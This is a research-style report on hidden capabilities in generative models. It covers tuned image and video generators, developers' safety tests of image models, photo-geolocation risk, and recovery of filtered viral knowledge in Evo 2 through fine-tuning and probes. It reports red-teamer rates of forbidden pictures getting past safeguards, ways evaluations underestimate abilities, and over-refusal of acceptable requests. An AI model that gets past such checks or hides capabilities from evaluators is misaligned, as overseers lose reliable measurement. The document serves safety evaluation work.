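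Voting helped because the model often outlined an object correctly but painted it the wrong colour. When Jadon and colleagues kept the shapes of the painted regions but gave each one its correct category, the single-attempt score rose from 65.4 to 85.9. One eighth of the way through training, the corrected score was already 83.6, while the ordinary score was only 51.1. The later training therefore mainly taught the model to follow the colour instructions. But the model had already seen 2.4 million samples by that early point, so the result does not show that the original generator could outline the regions equally well.

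Several of their experiments show how easily tuning can give a misleading picture of a model:

- A version that always saw the same colour for each category scored 53.9 with those colours but 7.1 when the prompt assigned new ones. Training with random colours gave 51.0 on new assignments.
- When Jadon and colleagues updated only the last four blocks of the network, the mean error on surface normals was 35.2 degrees. It was 18.9 when they updated the whole network.
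- LoRA matched full fine-tuning on depth and normals for the smaller model, but scored about 12 points lower on semantic segmentation.

A tester who tried only LoRA would have judged the model's depth estimation accurately but underestimated its segmentation.

The choice of generator also matters, but prompting without tuning exaggerates the differences. On ReasonSeg, with a language model rewriting the requests, the smaller FLUX.2 model scored 24.1 before tuning and 67.9 after. Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 with neither tuning nor rewriting, and its tuned version, Vision Banana, scored 79.3. Tuning therefore narrowed the gap between the two generators from about 46 points to about 11.

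Training on a benchmark's own data can also make a large difference. When Jadon and colleagues added training images from some of the benchmarks, the larger model's mean error for surface normals on indoor rooms fell from 19.9 to 13.5 degrees, well below Vision Banana's, but its error rose on two other datasets. Specialists that trained on a benchmark's own data may therefore lead partly because of that data.

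The open models kept most of their image-editing ability. Their automated scores for following text prompts fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.74 for the smaller model and from 0.81 to 0.78 for the larger.

### From furniture and cars to other objects

Neither project tested whether a generator can segment kinds of object that its tuning masks left out. Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash (2026), in *gen2seg*, did. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 86,000 synthetic pictures with masks for indoor furnishings and cars only. Their training objective has three parts:

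$$L = L_{\text{var}} + \lambda_{\text{sep}} L_{\text{sep}} + \lambda_{\text{mean}} L_{\text{mean}}$$

The term $L_{\text{var}}$ penalizes variation in colour within an object, $L_{\text{sep}}$ penalizes pixels elsewhere that resemble the object's average colour, and $L_{\text{mean}}$ penalizes objects whose average colours are too similar. The two $\lambda$ values weight the last two terms. The model can use any colours that satisfy these conditions.

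To test the models, they marked a point at the centre of an object and compared the resulting mask with the true one. The main comparison was with SAM, a predecessor of SAM 3 trained on 1.1 billion masks of all kinds of things. They also trained three other systems on the furniture and car masks: MAE, which had learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures; DINO, which had learned to represent a picture the same way after alterations such as cropping; and SimpleClick, a segmentation program built on MAE. The table gives the average intersection over union in percent.

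| Model | Large everyday objects | Small everyday objects | Paintings | Fine structures such as wires | X-rays of luggage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 57.0 | 56.9 | 50.2 | 16.8 | 44.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, tuned | 57.6 | 8.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 | 30.9 |
| MAE (base size), tuned | 44.6 | 2.9 | 34.3 | 31.1 | 21.6 |
| DINO, tuned | 35.0 | 1.7 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 14.9 |
| SimpleClick, tuned | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

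None of the everyday objects belong to a category in the tuning data. Stable Diffusion matched SAM on the large ones and was three times as good on fine structures, but it did very poorly on small objects. Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash suspect its original training favoured prominent objects, and they also tuned it at a lower resolution than SAM's. When they limited the tuning masks to books, chairs, lamps, tables and pillows, it still scored 47.6 on large objects.

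This is strong evidence that the tuning drew on something more general than knowledge of furniture. Stable Diffusion's original training data included many people and animals, so only the masks were new to it.

SimpleClick failed even though it started from the same pretrained MAE network and was trained on the same masks. Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash attribute this to the part that draws its masks, which was trained from scratch and only on furniture and cars. They reused MAE's own picture-drawing layers instead. The same pretrained network can therefore look capable or almost useless depending on what the tester attaches to it.

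They also suggest that only generative models generalize this way, but the DINO result doesn't support such a strong claim. DINO is not a generator, yet it scored 35.0 on large objects, and the new layer needed to connect it to a picture decoder may have held it back.

### From synthetic people to real video

*Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) extended the approach to video. Its model, GenCeption, is a tuned version of WAN 2.1, an open-weight text-to-video generator. WAN normally starts from noise and takes 50 steps to produce a video. GenCeption instead receives a clean video and an instruction, such as a request for depth, and produces its output in a single pass. WAN had learned to predict the noise minus the video, so Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of its output to make it closer to a video from the start. They found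 that this speeds up the tuning.

Their own tuning data consist of 7,500 synthetic videos of people, made from 800 digital figures and 200 recorded motions. For depth, they added a few public synthetic datasets. The table compares the results on three depth benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters | Frames of depth training data | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCeption, large | 14 billion | 1.23 million | 7.1% |
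| GenCeption, small | 1.3 billion | 1.23 million | 9.4% |
| VGGT-Ω | 1 billion | about 600 million | 6.7% |
| D4RT | 1 billion | about 86 million | 8.2% |
| Depth Anything 3 | 1.15 billion | about 200 million | 9.6% |

Wang and colleagues say that GenCeption performs comparably to leading models with 7 to 500 times less training data. The difference in the table is about 70 to 490 times when counted in frames. The comparison excludes the videos WAN was originally trained on. Model size also matters, since the small version of GenCeption beat only Depth Anything 3.

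Unlike Gabeur and colleagues, they ran controls. After tuning on only the 7,500 videos of people, the small WAN model had an average depth error of 12.2%, compared with 15.4% for VideoMAE V2, a network of similar size that learned to fill in hidden parts of videos. A copy of WAN's network with random weights barely improved during training, so the tuning videos could not have taught the task by themselves. The advantage over VideoMAE V2 is harder to interpret because the two networks also differ in design and original training data.

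GenCeption's scores on real footage show that it can transfer what it learned from synthetic scenes. Wang and colleagues also show it handling animals and robots, although their own videos had only human subjects. In one example, it picked out a cat's whiskers in finer detail than anything in the tuning data. The evidence for animals and robots consists only of pictures, with no scores, so it is unclear how often this transfer works.

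Adding new parts to the network hurt performance here too. To predict the positions of a person's joints as coordinates, Wang and colleagues gave the network extra inputs that it had to learn from scratch. When they trained this task together with the others, the predicted joint positions became much less accurate, and performance on some of the other tasks fell. They recommend changing the original network as little as possible.

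### Depth from a frozen Veo 3

In *Gen4U*, King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) left the generator unchanged. They added noise to a video, ran Google's Veo 3 on it once, and trained small networks to predict the answer from Veo 3's activations. The best results usually came from activations about three quarters of the way through Veo 3, with a moderate amount of noise.

On a dataset of subtle actions, such as pouring something and only pretending to pour it, this method identified 72.6% of the actions correctly. V-JEPA, a network designed for understanding video, scored 72.2%, and an older video generator scored 59.7%. The trained reader needed good activations to do this. Its accuracy was only about 15 to 30% when King and colleagues took the activations from a video that was 90% of the way to pure noise.

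Veo 3 did less well at describing photographs. Its caption score was 102, while SigLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, scored 118.5. Veo 3 had scored only 69.3 before the resolution was doubled.

Veo 3 could not shade intermediate distances in the prompt-only tests, but King and colleagues were able to estimate depth in indoor scenes from its frozen activations. Their relative error was 7.5%, compared with 8.4% for the best earlier result from a frozen video model. Their depth reader had 23 million trainable parameters, far more than a linear probe, so it may have computed some of the depth information itself.

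## What developers' safety documents test in models that make or read images

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card or model card, which describes the model, its limitations and its safety tests. The cards for image generators report two kinds of test. One measures how often users can get forbidden pictures past the safeguards, and the other measures whether the model could help someone cause severe harm. A hidden ability could mainly make the second kind of test unreliable, and companies have used quite different methods for those tests.

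| Generator | Harmful-output tests | Basis for judging severe-harm capability | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4o image generation (OpenAI, March 2025) | Prompts from outside testers, synthetic prompts and realistic prompts | Earlier evaluations of GPT-4o | The launch triggered no further evaluations |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Google, November 2025) | Automated tests, human reviews and red teaming | Evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro reached no critical level |
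| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Google, February 2026) | Automated tests, human reviews and red teaming | Evaluations of Gemini 3.1 Pro | The generator is unlikely to reach a critical level |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (OpenAI, April 2026) | Adversarial prompts | Biology infographics checked by an expert; argument alone for cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | Safeguards set as if the model were High in biology |
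| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (OpenAI, September 2026) | Adversarial prompts in nine categories | Biology and cybersecurity questions answered inside pictures; argument alone for self-improvement | Below High in both areas, with the biology safeguards kept |

OpenAI released a newer version, Images 2.6, on November 4, 2026. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) describes faster generation, more precise editing and animated pictures, and reports that OpenAI's generators produce 4 billion images a week. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for Images 2.6 covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and ways of marking pictures as AI-made.

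### How often forbidden pictures get through

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator added to ChatGPT in March 2025. Outside testers, called red teamers, looked for ways around its safeguards. OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test that measured how often the system produced a forbidden picture and how often it refused an acceptable request. With filters on the prompts and pictures, the system produced something forbidden in 4.5% of cases. When the chat model could also refuse, this fell to 2.9%, but the share of acceptable requests refused rose from 5.9% to 14.4%.

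OpenAI also tested one of the filters separately. It did not allow users to edit realistic pictures of children, so it had trained a classifier to detect such pictures among uploaded images. On a set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier found 97% of them, but a fifth of the images it labelled as realistic children were something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat borderline cases as children.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports tests with prompts designed to break OpenAI's rules. In the standard mode, OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures. An automated grader, which judged each picture ten times, flagged 685 of them (22.0%) as breaking the rules. The filters caught 658 of these, leaving 27, or 0.9% of all the pictures. In "thinking" mode, which adds reasoning and web search, only 6.7% of the pictures broke the rules before filtering, but the filters caught a smaller share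 of them, so the final figure was almost the same, at 0.8%.

OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so the difference between 22.0% and 6.7% does not mean that this mode is less able to draw forbidden content. A harmful-output test measures the model and its safeguards together, so a low score is compatible with any level of underlying ability.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) compares two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0. Forbidden pictures reached the user for 1.09% of the adversarial prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0. None of the differences was statistically significant. For Sunburst, the rate ranged from zero for extremism to 2.86% for a category covering violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The rate for Images 2.0 was nearly twice the one in its own card, so either the prompts or the grading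 must have changed. Comparing such percentages across cards is therefore a poor way to judge which generator is safer.

### From GPT-4o's scores to answers written inside pictures

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds for severe harm. For 4o image generation, the company relied on its earlier evaluations of GPT-4o, the language model that contains the generator. A footnote in OpenAI's addendum on the generator states that the launch did not trigger any further evaluations. The *GPT-4o System Card* had rated the model low in three of the framework's four categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion.

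The same addendum warns that, without safety controls, the generator could provide schematics and instructions for making weapons. The decision had some logic, because if GPT-4o knew too little to help in words, it would probably know too little to help in a diagram. But a diagram can be easier for a beginner to follow than the same information in text, and an evaluation of GPT-4o's text answers would not measure that difference.

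Thirteen months later, OpenAI tested this directly in Images 2.0. It wrote prompts for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make biotoxins and other dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to assess the results. In what OpenAI calls "limited cases", the expert judged the pictures accurate enough to potentially help a novice with harmful tasks. OpenAI then applied the safeguards it uses for models rated High in biology, including a monitor that checks every prompt and picture. It tested the monitor on 772 images of this kind.

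The card does not give the number of prompts or the share that produced a useful picture. Those figures hardly matter for a positive result, because a few accurate pictures are enough to justify safeguards, whether or not a better prompt or further training would have produced more. If the expert had found nothing useful, the result would have been much weaker evidence, because other prompts might have worked where OpenAI's failed.

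OpenAI did not run tests for the framework's other two categories, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It argued that an image model cannot write and run code in a way that would let someone scale up cyberattacks or let AI improve itself. This argument is stronger for running code than for writing it, because Images 2.0 can draw dense text, and a person or a text-recognition program can copy a script out of a picture. That may be enough for an attacker, even though the model cannot run the script.

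By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped relying on this argument for cyberattacks. It tested Images 2.5 on the biology and cybersecurity questions it uses for language models, telling the generator to draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer. OpenAI graded only the final answer, using its usual criteria. It concluded that neither Sunburst nor Flare had crossed the High threshold in either area, but kept the biology safeguards as a precaution. It still relied on argument to dismiss self-improvement.

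This attempts to test a generator through its own kind of output, but it has the same problem that Di and colleagues had with masks and depth maps, which is that the format can cause a wrong answer. A generator may get a question wrong because it doesn't know the answer, runs out of room to reason in a picture, or draws the wrong letter. If it can work out the answers to 80% of the questions but draws only three quarters of those answers correctly, it will score 60%, and the tester will underestimate what it knows.

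Grading only the final answer helps, because badly drawn reasoning doesn't lower the score. A simple control would help more. The tester could give the generator the correct answers, ask it to draw them in the same layout and count the mistakes. If it copied nearly all of them correctly, drawing errors could not explain a low score. The card reports neither such a control nor the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the thresholds the two models were.

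### Google's inferences from other Gemini models

The many capability results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) measure picture quality. People compared the outputs of several generators, and Google converted their choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where the gap between two scores predicts how often one side wins. On infographics, Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1268 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 scored 1087. On the usual chess scale, this gap means people would prefer Google's picture about 74% of the time.

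The card for this generator, also called Nano Banana Pro, gives results in 16 categories, such as drawing text, editing charts and combining several pictures. None of them requires a mask, a depth map or surface normals. The card's known limitations include limited "3D reasoning" and occasional confusion between left and right. Five months later, Google DeepMind tuned the generator to make Vision Banana, which beat specialist software at estimating depth. Readers could not have predicted that result from the card, though the stated limitation may still be accurate, because estimating the distance of each pixel is a narrower task than 3D reasoning.

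For severe harm, the card refers to the tests of Gemini 3 Pro, the model on which Google built the generator, and repeats that Gemini 3 Pro reached no critical capability level. It states that Google tests in line with its safety framework, but gives no separate result for the generator. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, Google reassesses a later version of a model when it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Google decides this from a range of evaluations, including general capability, coding, reasoning and languages. An unadvertised skill at measuring distance would trigger a reassessment only if one of those evaluations happened to reveal it.

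Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) covers a generator built on Gemini 3 Flash, but bases its conclusion about critical levels on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's most generally capable model at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached no critical level, and Google's assessments indicated that the generator was likely to perform similarly. Google was therefore confident that the generator was unlikely to reach one either.

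This kind of inference works if the stronger model is at least as good as the weaker one at every dangerous task. That is a reasonable assumption for knowledge of chemistry or skill at hacking, but it is less safe for pictures. In the same card, the Flash generator scored 1073 for overall preference and Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1021, although Flash models are Google's smaller line. At those scores, people would prefer the Flash generator's picture about 57% of the time. For infographics without web search, Gemini 3 Pro Image scored higher, at 1102 to the Flash generator's 1074. A ranking by general ability doesn't settle which generator is better at a particular visual task. The Flash generator can also reply in text, so Google could have given it the standard text questions without having to read answers out of pictures.

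None of the cards for Gemini 3 Pro Image, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 reports fitting linear probes, or fine-tuning the generator to see what else it could do. Google mentions supervised fine-tuning, but as one way it made the models safer. The addendum for 4o describes a safety evaluation built on prompts from three sources. The published conclusions rest on prompting, evaluations of related language models and, for some categories, argument. Companies also run tests that they do not publish, so they may have tried stronger methods.

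### Working out where someone took a photograph

The ability to work out where a photograph was taken is much more obviously dangerous than the ability to produce masks or depth maps, because a stalker could use it to find someone who has kept their address private. The models best known for this ability are chatbots that read images and answer in text.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) accompanied the version of GPT-4 that let users upload pictures. It warned that the model's ability to work out where a picture was taken could reveal the location of people who want to keep it private. The model generally could not narrow the location further than the city, and OpenAI thought this made it less likely that anyone could find a person's precise location "via the model alone".

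The reassurance depends heavily on the last four words, because someone looking for a particular person seldom starts with only a photograph. They may know the person's job, friends or gym, and the name of a city can make those clues useful. The reassurance also applied to one model at one time, and it would no longer hold once a later model could identify a street.

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length about pictures, and users soon began testing whether it could tell where photographs were taken. According to the technology site TechSpot, they uploaded images ranging from restaurant menus to selfies and told o3 to imagine it was playing GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess locations from street-level images. TechSpot adds that the ability predates o3. Users needed no special skill to elicit it. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is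 surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, recommends taking a photograph without obvious landmarks and asking o3 to guess the location, which was possible on a $20-a-month plan.

All Global News' *Reverse Location Search with ChatGPT*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that o3 sometimes got stuck in a loop or named the wrong place, and that some guesses were far off. In one comparison, o3 did better than the older GPT-4o, which wrongly guessed a British pub. The article also notes that OpenAI's safety report for o3 and its smaller sibling o4-mini does not specifically address the issue. OpenAI may have tested it anyway, but readers could not learn from the safety report whether the reassurance from 2023 still held.

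PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) quotes OpenAI's reply to TechCrunch. OpenAI presented the ability partly as a benefit that could, for example, help find a location in an emergency. It also said that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and was monitoring for abuse.

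Safeguards against identifying people do little about the most worrying case, a stalker who already knows who is in a picture and wants to know where it was taken. The picture may not show a person at all, since a view from a bedroom window can reveal an address. A tourist who has forgotten the name of a village would ask the same question about a similar picture, so the model cannot easily tell the two requests apart. PetaPixel raises the possibility of someone using an Instagram Story to find a person's current location, which would leave the victim little time to react.

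### Measuring location-finding properly

Users' trials show that o3 could sometimes locate a photograph, but not how often, because people are more likely to share successes than failures. The model may also have used information from outside the image. Willison found that he had to turn off ChatGPT's memory because it would otherwise "cheat" by using his previous conversations. A photograph's file can contain the coordinates where it was taken, and a web search may find the same picture with a caption.

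A controlled test would use new, unpublished photographs with the coordinates removed from the files, in accounts with no history. It would report the share of guesses that fall within a chosen distance of the right place:

$$A_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,D(\hat p_i, p_i) \le r\,\big]$$

where $p_i$ is the true location of photograph $i$, $\hat p_i$ the model's guess, $D$ the distance between them along the Earth's surface and $r$ the chosen radius. The term in brackets counts as 1 when the guess is close enough and 0 when it is not.

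The choice of radius $r$ matters a great deal for safety. A guess known to be within 25 kilometres leaves almost 2,000 square kilometres to search, while a guess within 1 kilometre leaves about 3. Two models could name the right city equally often and still differ enormously in how useful they are to a stalker. Testers should report results at several radii and run the test both with and without web search, since an attacker would use whichever works better.

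Accuracy alone would still not show how much the model adds to what people can do without it. On a similar question about biological weapons, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* cites preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices doing laboratory work with help from language models against novices who had only the internet. A trial like this would be far easier to run for photographs. Volunteers could supply pictures of places they are happy to reveal, and two groups could try to locate them, one with the model and one with ordinary maps and search engines. The model's contribution would be the difference between the groups in success and time taken.

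### Surveillance, targeting and the tools people already have

It is reasonable to worry about unmeasured perceptual abilities. Surveillance systems need to find people and objects in large numbers of pictures, and a model that can outline whatever a phrase describes would let an operator search for "the man who put down the rucksack" without first training a detector. A model that can work out where a picture was taken would help someone follow a person from one post to the next. Depth estimates in metres could help a drone navigate or help someone locate an object relative to the camera. A company cannot choose safeguards for these abilities if it has not measured them.

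A common objection is that hidden perceptual abilities are the wrong thing to worry about. The companies' frameworks do not list segmentation or depth estimation as hazards. Neither Google's four risk domains nor OpenAI's three tracked categories include surveillance or the tracking of individuals. Google chose its domains because it judged severe harm most likely there, and it continues to look for others, so it may have left these out after considering how severe the harm would be. Stalking can ruin or end a life, but these frameworks mainly address harm on a much larger scale.

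Another part of the reply is that anyone can already download specialist software that does these jobs. On this view, the relevant risk is the marginal risk, meaning the harm a person could do with the model beyond what they could do with the best available alternative. Google reasons this way about weapons. In its red-teaming exercises, experts compared Gemini 3 Pro's answers at each stage of a scenario with what was already available on the internet. Its answers about nuclear threats were generally accurate and actionable but contained little new information. Google counted this lack of new information in the model's favour.

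This reply is convincing for ordinary segmentation and depth estimation. In the tests by Di and colleagues, the specialist Depth Anything V2 was more accurate on indoor rooms than any of the generators, and hundreds of times faster than Qwen-Edit-2511. Someone building a surveillance system would have no good reason to choose the generator. Vision Banana did beat several specialists, but mostly by margins too small to change that choice. Estimating surface normals adds even less risk, since it is hard to think of an attack that depends on them.

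Depth is also seldom the limiting factor in targeting. Vision Banana's estimate for the temple in Kyoto was off by less than a metre, but that precision is useless to an attacker who knows the camera's position only to within a kilometre, because the error in the camera's position is so much larger. If the attacker knows exactly where the camera was, they can often find the building on a map without a depth model. Depth estimates from a single photograph matter more to a moving machine that carries its own camera, but fast specialist software is again the better choice for that purpose.

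The reply is somewhat weaker for requests that need reasoning. On these, the best generators, with prompts alone, beat SAM 3 by about eight points, even though a language model was directing SAM 3. That combined system is also fairly slow. The generators' lead was largest on manga, where there is no obvious danger.

The argument that a model adds little risk because alternatives exist fails, or is at least much harder to defend, when the task is locating photographs. Skilled investigators and keen GeoGuessr players can work from vegetation, road markings and the shape of a roof, but they need practice, and each picture takes time. Suppose an investigator spends 30 minutes on a photograph and a model spends one. For a single picture, the model saves 29 minutes, which a determined stalker would willingly spend. For 10,000 pictures, the investigator needs 5,000 hours, or about two and a half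 years of full-time work, while the model needs a week even if it handles them one at a time. The model also gives the ability to people who would never have learned to do it themselves.

Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats also found mostly time savings, which Google judged too small to cause additional severe harm. That judgement doesn't automatically apply to tracking people from their photographs. Faster reading doesn't remove the physical obstacles to building a weapon, such as obtaining materials and handling them in a laboratory, but tracking people involves few comparable obstacles and mostly takes time and skill.

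The reply also does not cover the infographics that OpenAI's expert assessed. Help with biological weapons is already on the companies' lists, and no free drawing program supplies the missing knowledge. For that ability, the question is what the picture adds to text that is already available, and experts have to answer it because comparing benchmark scores cannot.

To argue that an ability adds little risk, someone has to know that the model has it, how good it is and what else can do the same job. Researchers have done this work for masks and depth maps by prompting generators in unusual ways, tuning them and comparing them with specialist models, and the results are mostly reassuring. A company that has not looked for an ability can't draw the same conclusion about it, because the company has no results to compare with the alternatives.

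## Virus knowledge in Evo 2 after viral data were removed

A hidden ability in biology matters much more than one in outlining objects in images, because AI companies already count help with biological weapons among the severe harms they test for. Evo 2, a generative model trained on DNA, is a useful case because its developers tried to keep knowledge of dangerous viruses out of it. Its poor scores on such viruses suggested they had succeeded, but other researchers then got higher scores by fine-tuning the model, and almost the same scores by fitting a linear probe to the unchanged model.

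### How Evo 2 works and what its developers left out

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, February 2025) presents a model trained on 9.3 trillion of these letters from all branches of life. Evo 2 predicts each letter from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word, and it can write new DNA by choosing one likely letter after another. It can also help identify harmful mutations without labelled examples, because a change to a human gene is more likely to be harmful if it makes the sequence much less probable under the model. Brixi and colleagues report that this works well for variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

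The *Nature* version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), confirms that the model's parameters, code and training data are public. Anyone can therefore remove a filter or undo a refusal that the developers might add. Filtering the training data is meant to avoid this problem by giving the model less hazardous material to learn from. Brixi and colleagues left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, quote the developers as wanting to ensure that the model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses".

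To check whether the exclusion had worked, Brixi and colleagues measured the model's perplexity on the missing viruses:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log P(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})\right)$$

where $L$ is the length of the sequence and $P$ the probability that the model gave to the letter $x_j$ that actually came next. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a model that considers all four letters equally likely scores 4. Brixi and colleagues found high perplexity on the excluded viruses. Black and colleagues later measured a median of 3.83 on human-infecting viruses with the smaller version of Evo 2, which is barely better than guessing.

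Brixi and colleagues also found no correlation between Evo 2's probabilities and laboratory measurements of how well mutated viral proteins work. They considered this consistent with the exclusion "having the intended effect" of weakening performance. That wording is careful, but readers could easily take weak performance to mean missing knowledge, and both tests used only the model's output probabilities.

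### Scores after fine-tuning and probing

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 more thoroughly. Their framework, BioRiskEval, includes a test of whether the model ranks mutations of viral proteins in the same order as laboratory experiments do. The score is Spearman's rank correlation:

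$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of mutations and $d_i$ the difference between mutation $i$'s place in the two rankings. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. Suppose an experiment ranks five mutations 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a model ranks them 3, 4, 1, 2, 5. The squared differences add up to 16, so the correlation is 0.2. That is a poor ranking, but it is better than any of the average scores in the table.

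| How Wei and colleagues obtained the ranking | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Evo 2's own probabilities | 0.034 |
| Its own probabilities after 28.9 GPU-hours of fine-tuning on viral sequences | 0.164 |
| A linear probe on the unchanged model | 0.159 |

Fine-tuning raised the score nearly fivefold, but the improvement is small. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.034 means the model orders 51% of mutation pairs correctly, and 0.164 means 55%. Wei and colleagues also average the absolute value of each correlation, so a perfectly reversed ranking would count as a perfect one.

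The probe's result is more surprising because the model had not been changed. An evaluator who looked only at the output would have reported almost no ability, although the activations contained about as much usable information as the output did after fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning hardly improved the probe's performance. One explanation is that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to express in its probabilities what its layers already represented, but the two methods may have reached similar scores for different reasons.

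The probe also had an advantage because Wei and colleagues fitted it to 5,600 measurements from the same experiments they used to test it, whereas the score of 0.034 used no labels. Those labels probably account for part of the 0.159, since a probe on a language model not trained on DNA also found some signal.

Evo 2 could have learned something relevant to these viruses without seeing any of them. A mutation that stops a protein from folding is likely to damage it whether the protein belongs to a virus or a bacterium. This general knowledge would help with some predictions about viruses but not others, which would fit a low but nonzero score.

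### How far the recovered ability extends

Wei and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning on some viruses carries over to others. They fine-tuned the model on a genus, which is a group of related species, but left one species out. In less than one GPU-hour, the model's perplexity on the missing species fell to about the same level as its perplexity on harmless DNA from its original training. A filter that removed only a single dangerous species would therefore offer little protection.

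Transfer between genera was much weaker. In one family, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning lowered perplexity on the missing genus by about 20%, but perplexity remained above the level for harmless DNA. In another family, even 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement.

BioRiskEval also tests whether a probe can predict virulence, meaning how deadly a virus is. Predictions from the unchanged model's best layer had a Pearson correlation of 0.46 with the measured values, which corresponds to about 21% of the variation. Fine-tuning improved this by only about 5%. The data cover strains of a single type of virus, with 37 examples for fitting the probe and 332 for testing it. Closely related strains may have similar virulence, so the probe could have done fairly well by recognizing which strains resemble each other. Wei and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether the result holds for other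 viruses.

In their ethics statement, they write that the findings do not directly indicate capabilities that pose a real-world threat, and that the modest correlations make Evo 2 hard to exploit. They are concerned that developers may rely on filtering alone. Probes on Evo 2 also have protective uses. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses them to look for signs of antimicrobial resistance in DNA from mixed samples.

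In a separate test, Black and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans and another, as a control, on viruses that infect bacteria. On human-infecting viruses that neither copy had been trained on, the median perplexity was 3.55 for the first copy and 3.73 for the control, compared with 3.83 before fine-tuning. The difference between the two copies was not statistically significant, though there were only 12 test genomes. The first copy's perplexity fell to 2.16 on the sequences it was fine-tuned on, so most of what it learned did not carry over to new viruses.

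Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help a virus evade the immune system. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen mutation of this kind above a randomly chosen other one, so guessing scores 0.5. The copy fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses scored 0.59, while the original model and the control did no better than chance. They note that they had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model can take in at once, which may have lowered its scores. A specialist program scored 0.8, so someone who wanted such predictions would already have had a better tool.

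### Language models that resisted fine-tuning

Data filtering looked much more effective in a study of language models. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. They then tested the models on questions used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

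The standard version of this test partly measured how well a model could guess. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no apparent decline.

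The filtered models also resisted attempts by O'Brien and colleagues to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly disabled one such safeguard, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

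However, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues could block this with an additional safeguard, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A model that lacks a fact can therefore still be able to reason with it once it is supplied, and a test without reference material would miss that ability.

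### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a lot of fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues, who called filtering easy to undo, used fewer steps than O'Brien and colleagues, who called it resistant (2,000 against 10,000), but more computing time. Their fine-tuning took 28.9 GPU-hours on a slightly older chip. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the long runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about 10 GPU-hours and would cost about $50. They read the 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to restore the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this amount of fine-tuning is small in absolute terms.

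They expect suitable data to be the greater obstacle. They say the collection of tests and documents they drew from cost over $200,000 to make, and they suspect that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Suitable data is much easier to get for models of DNA and proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

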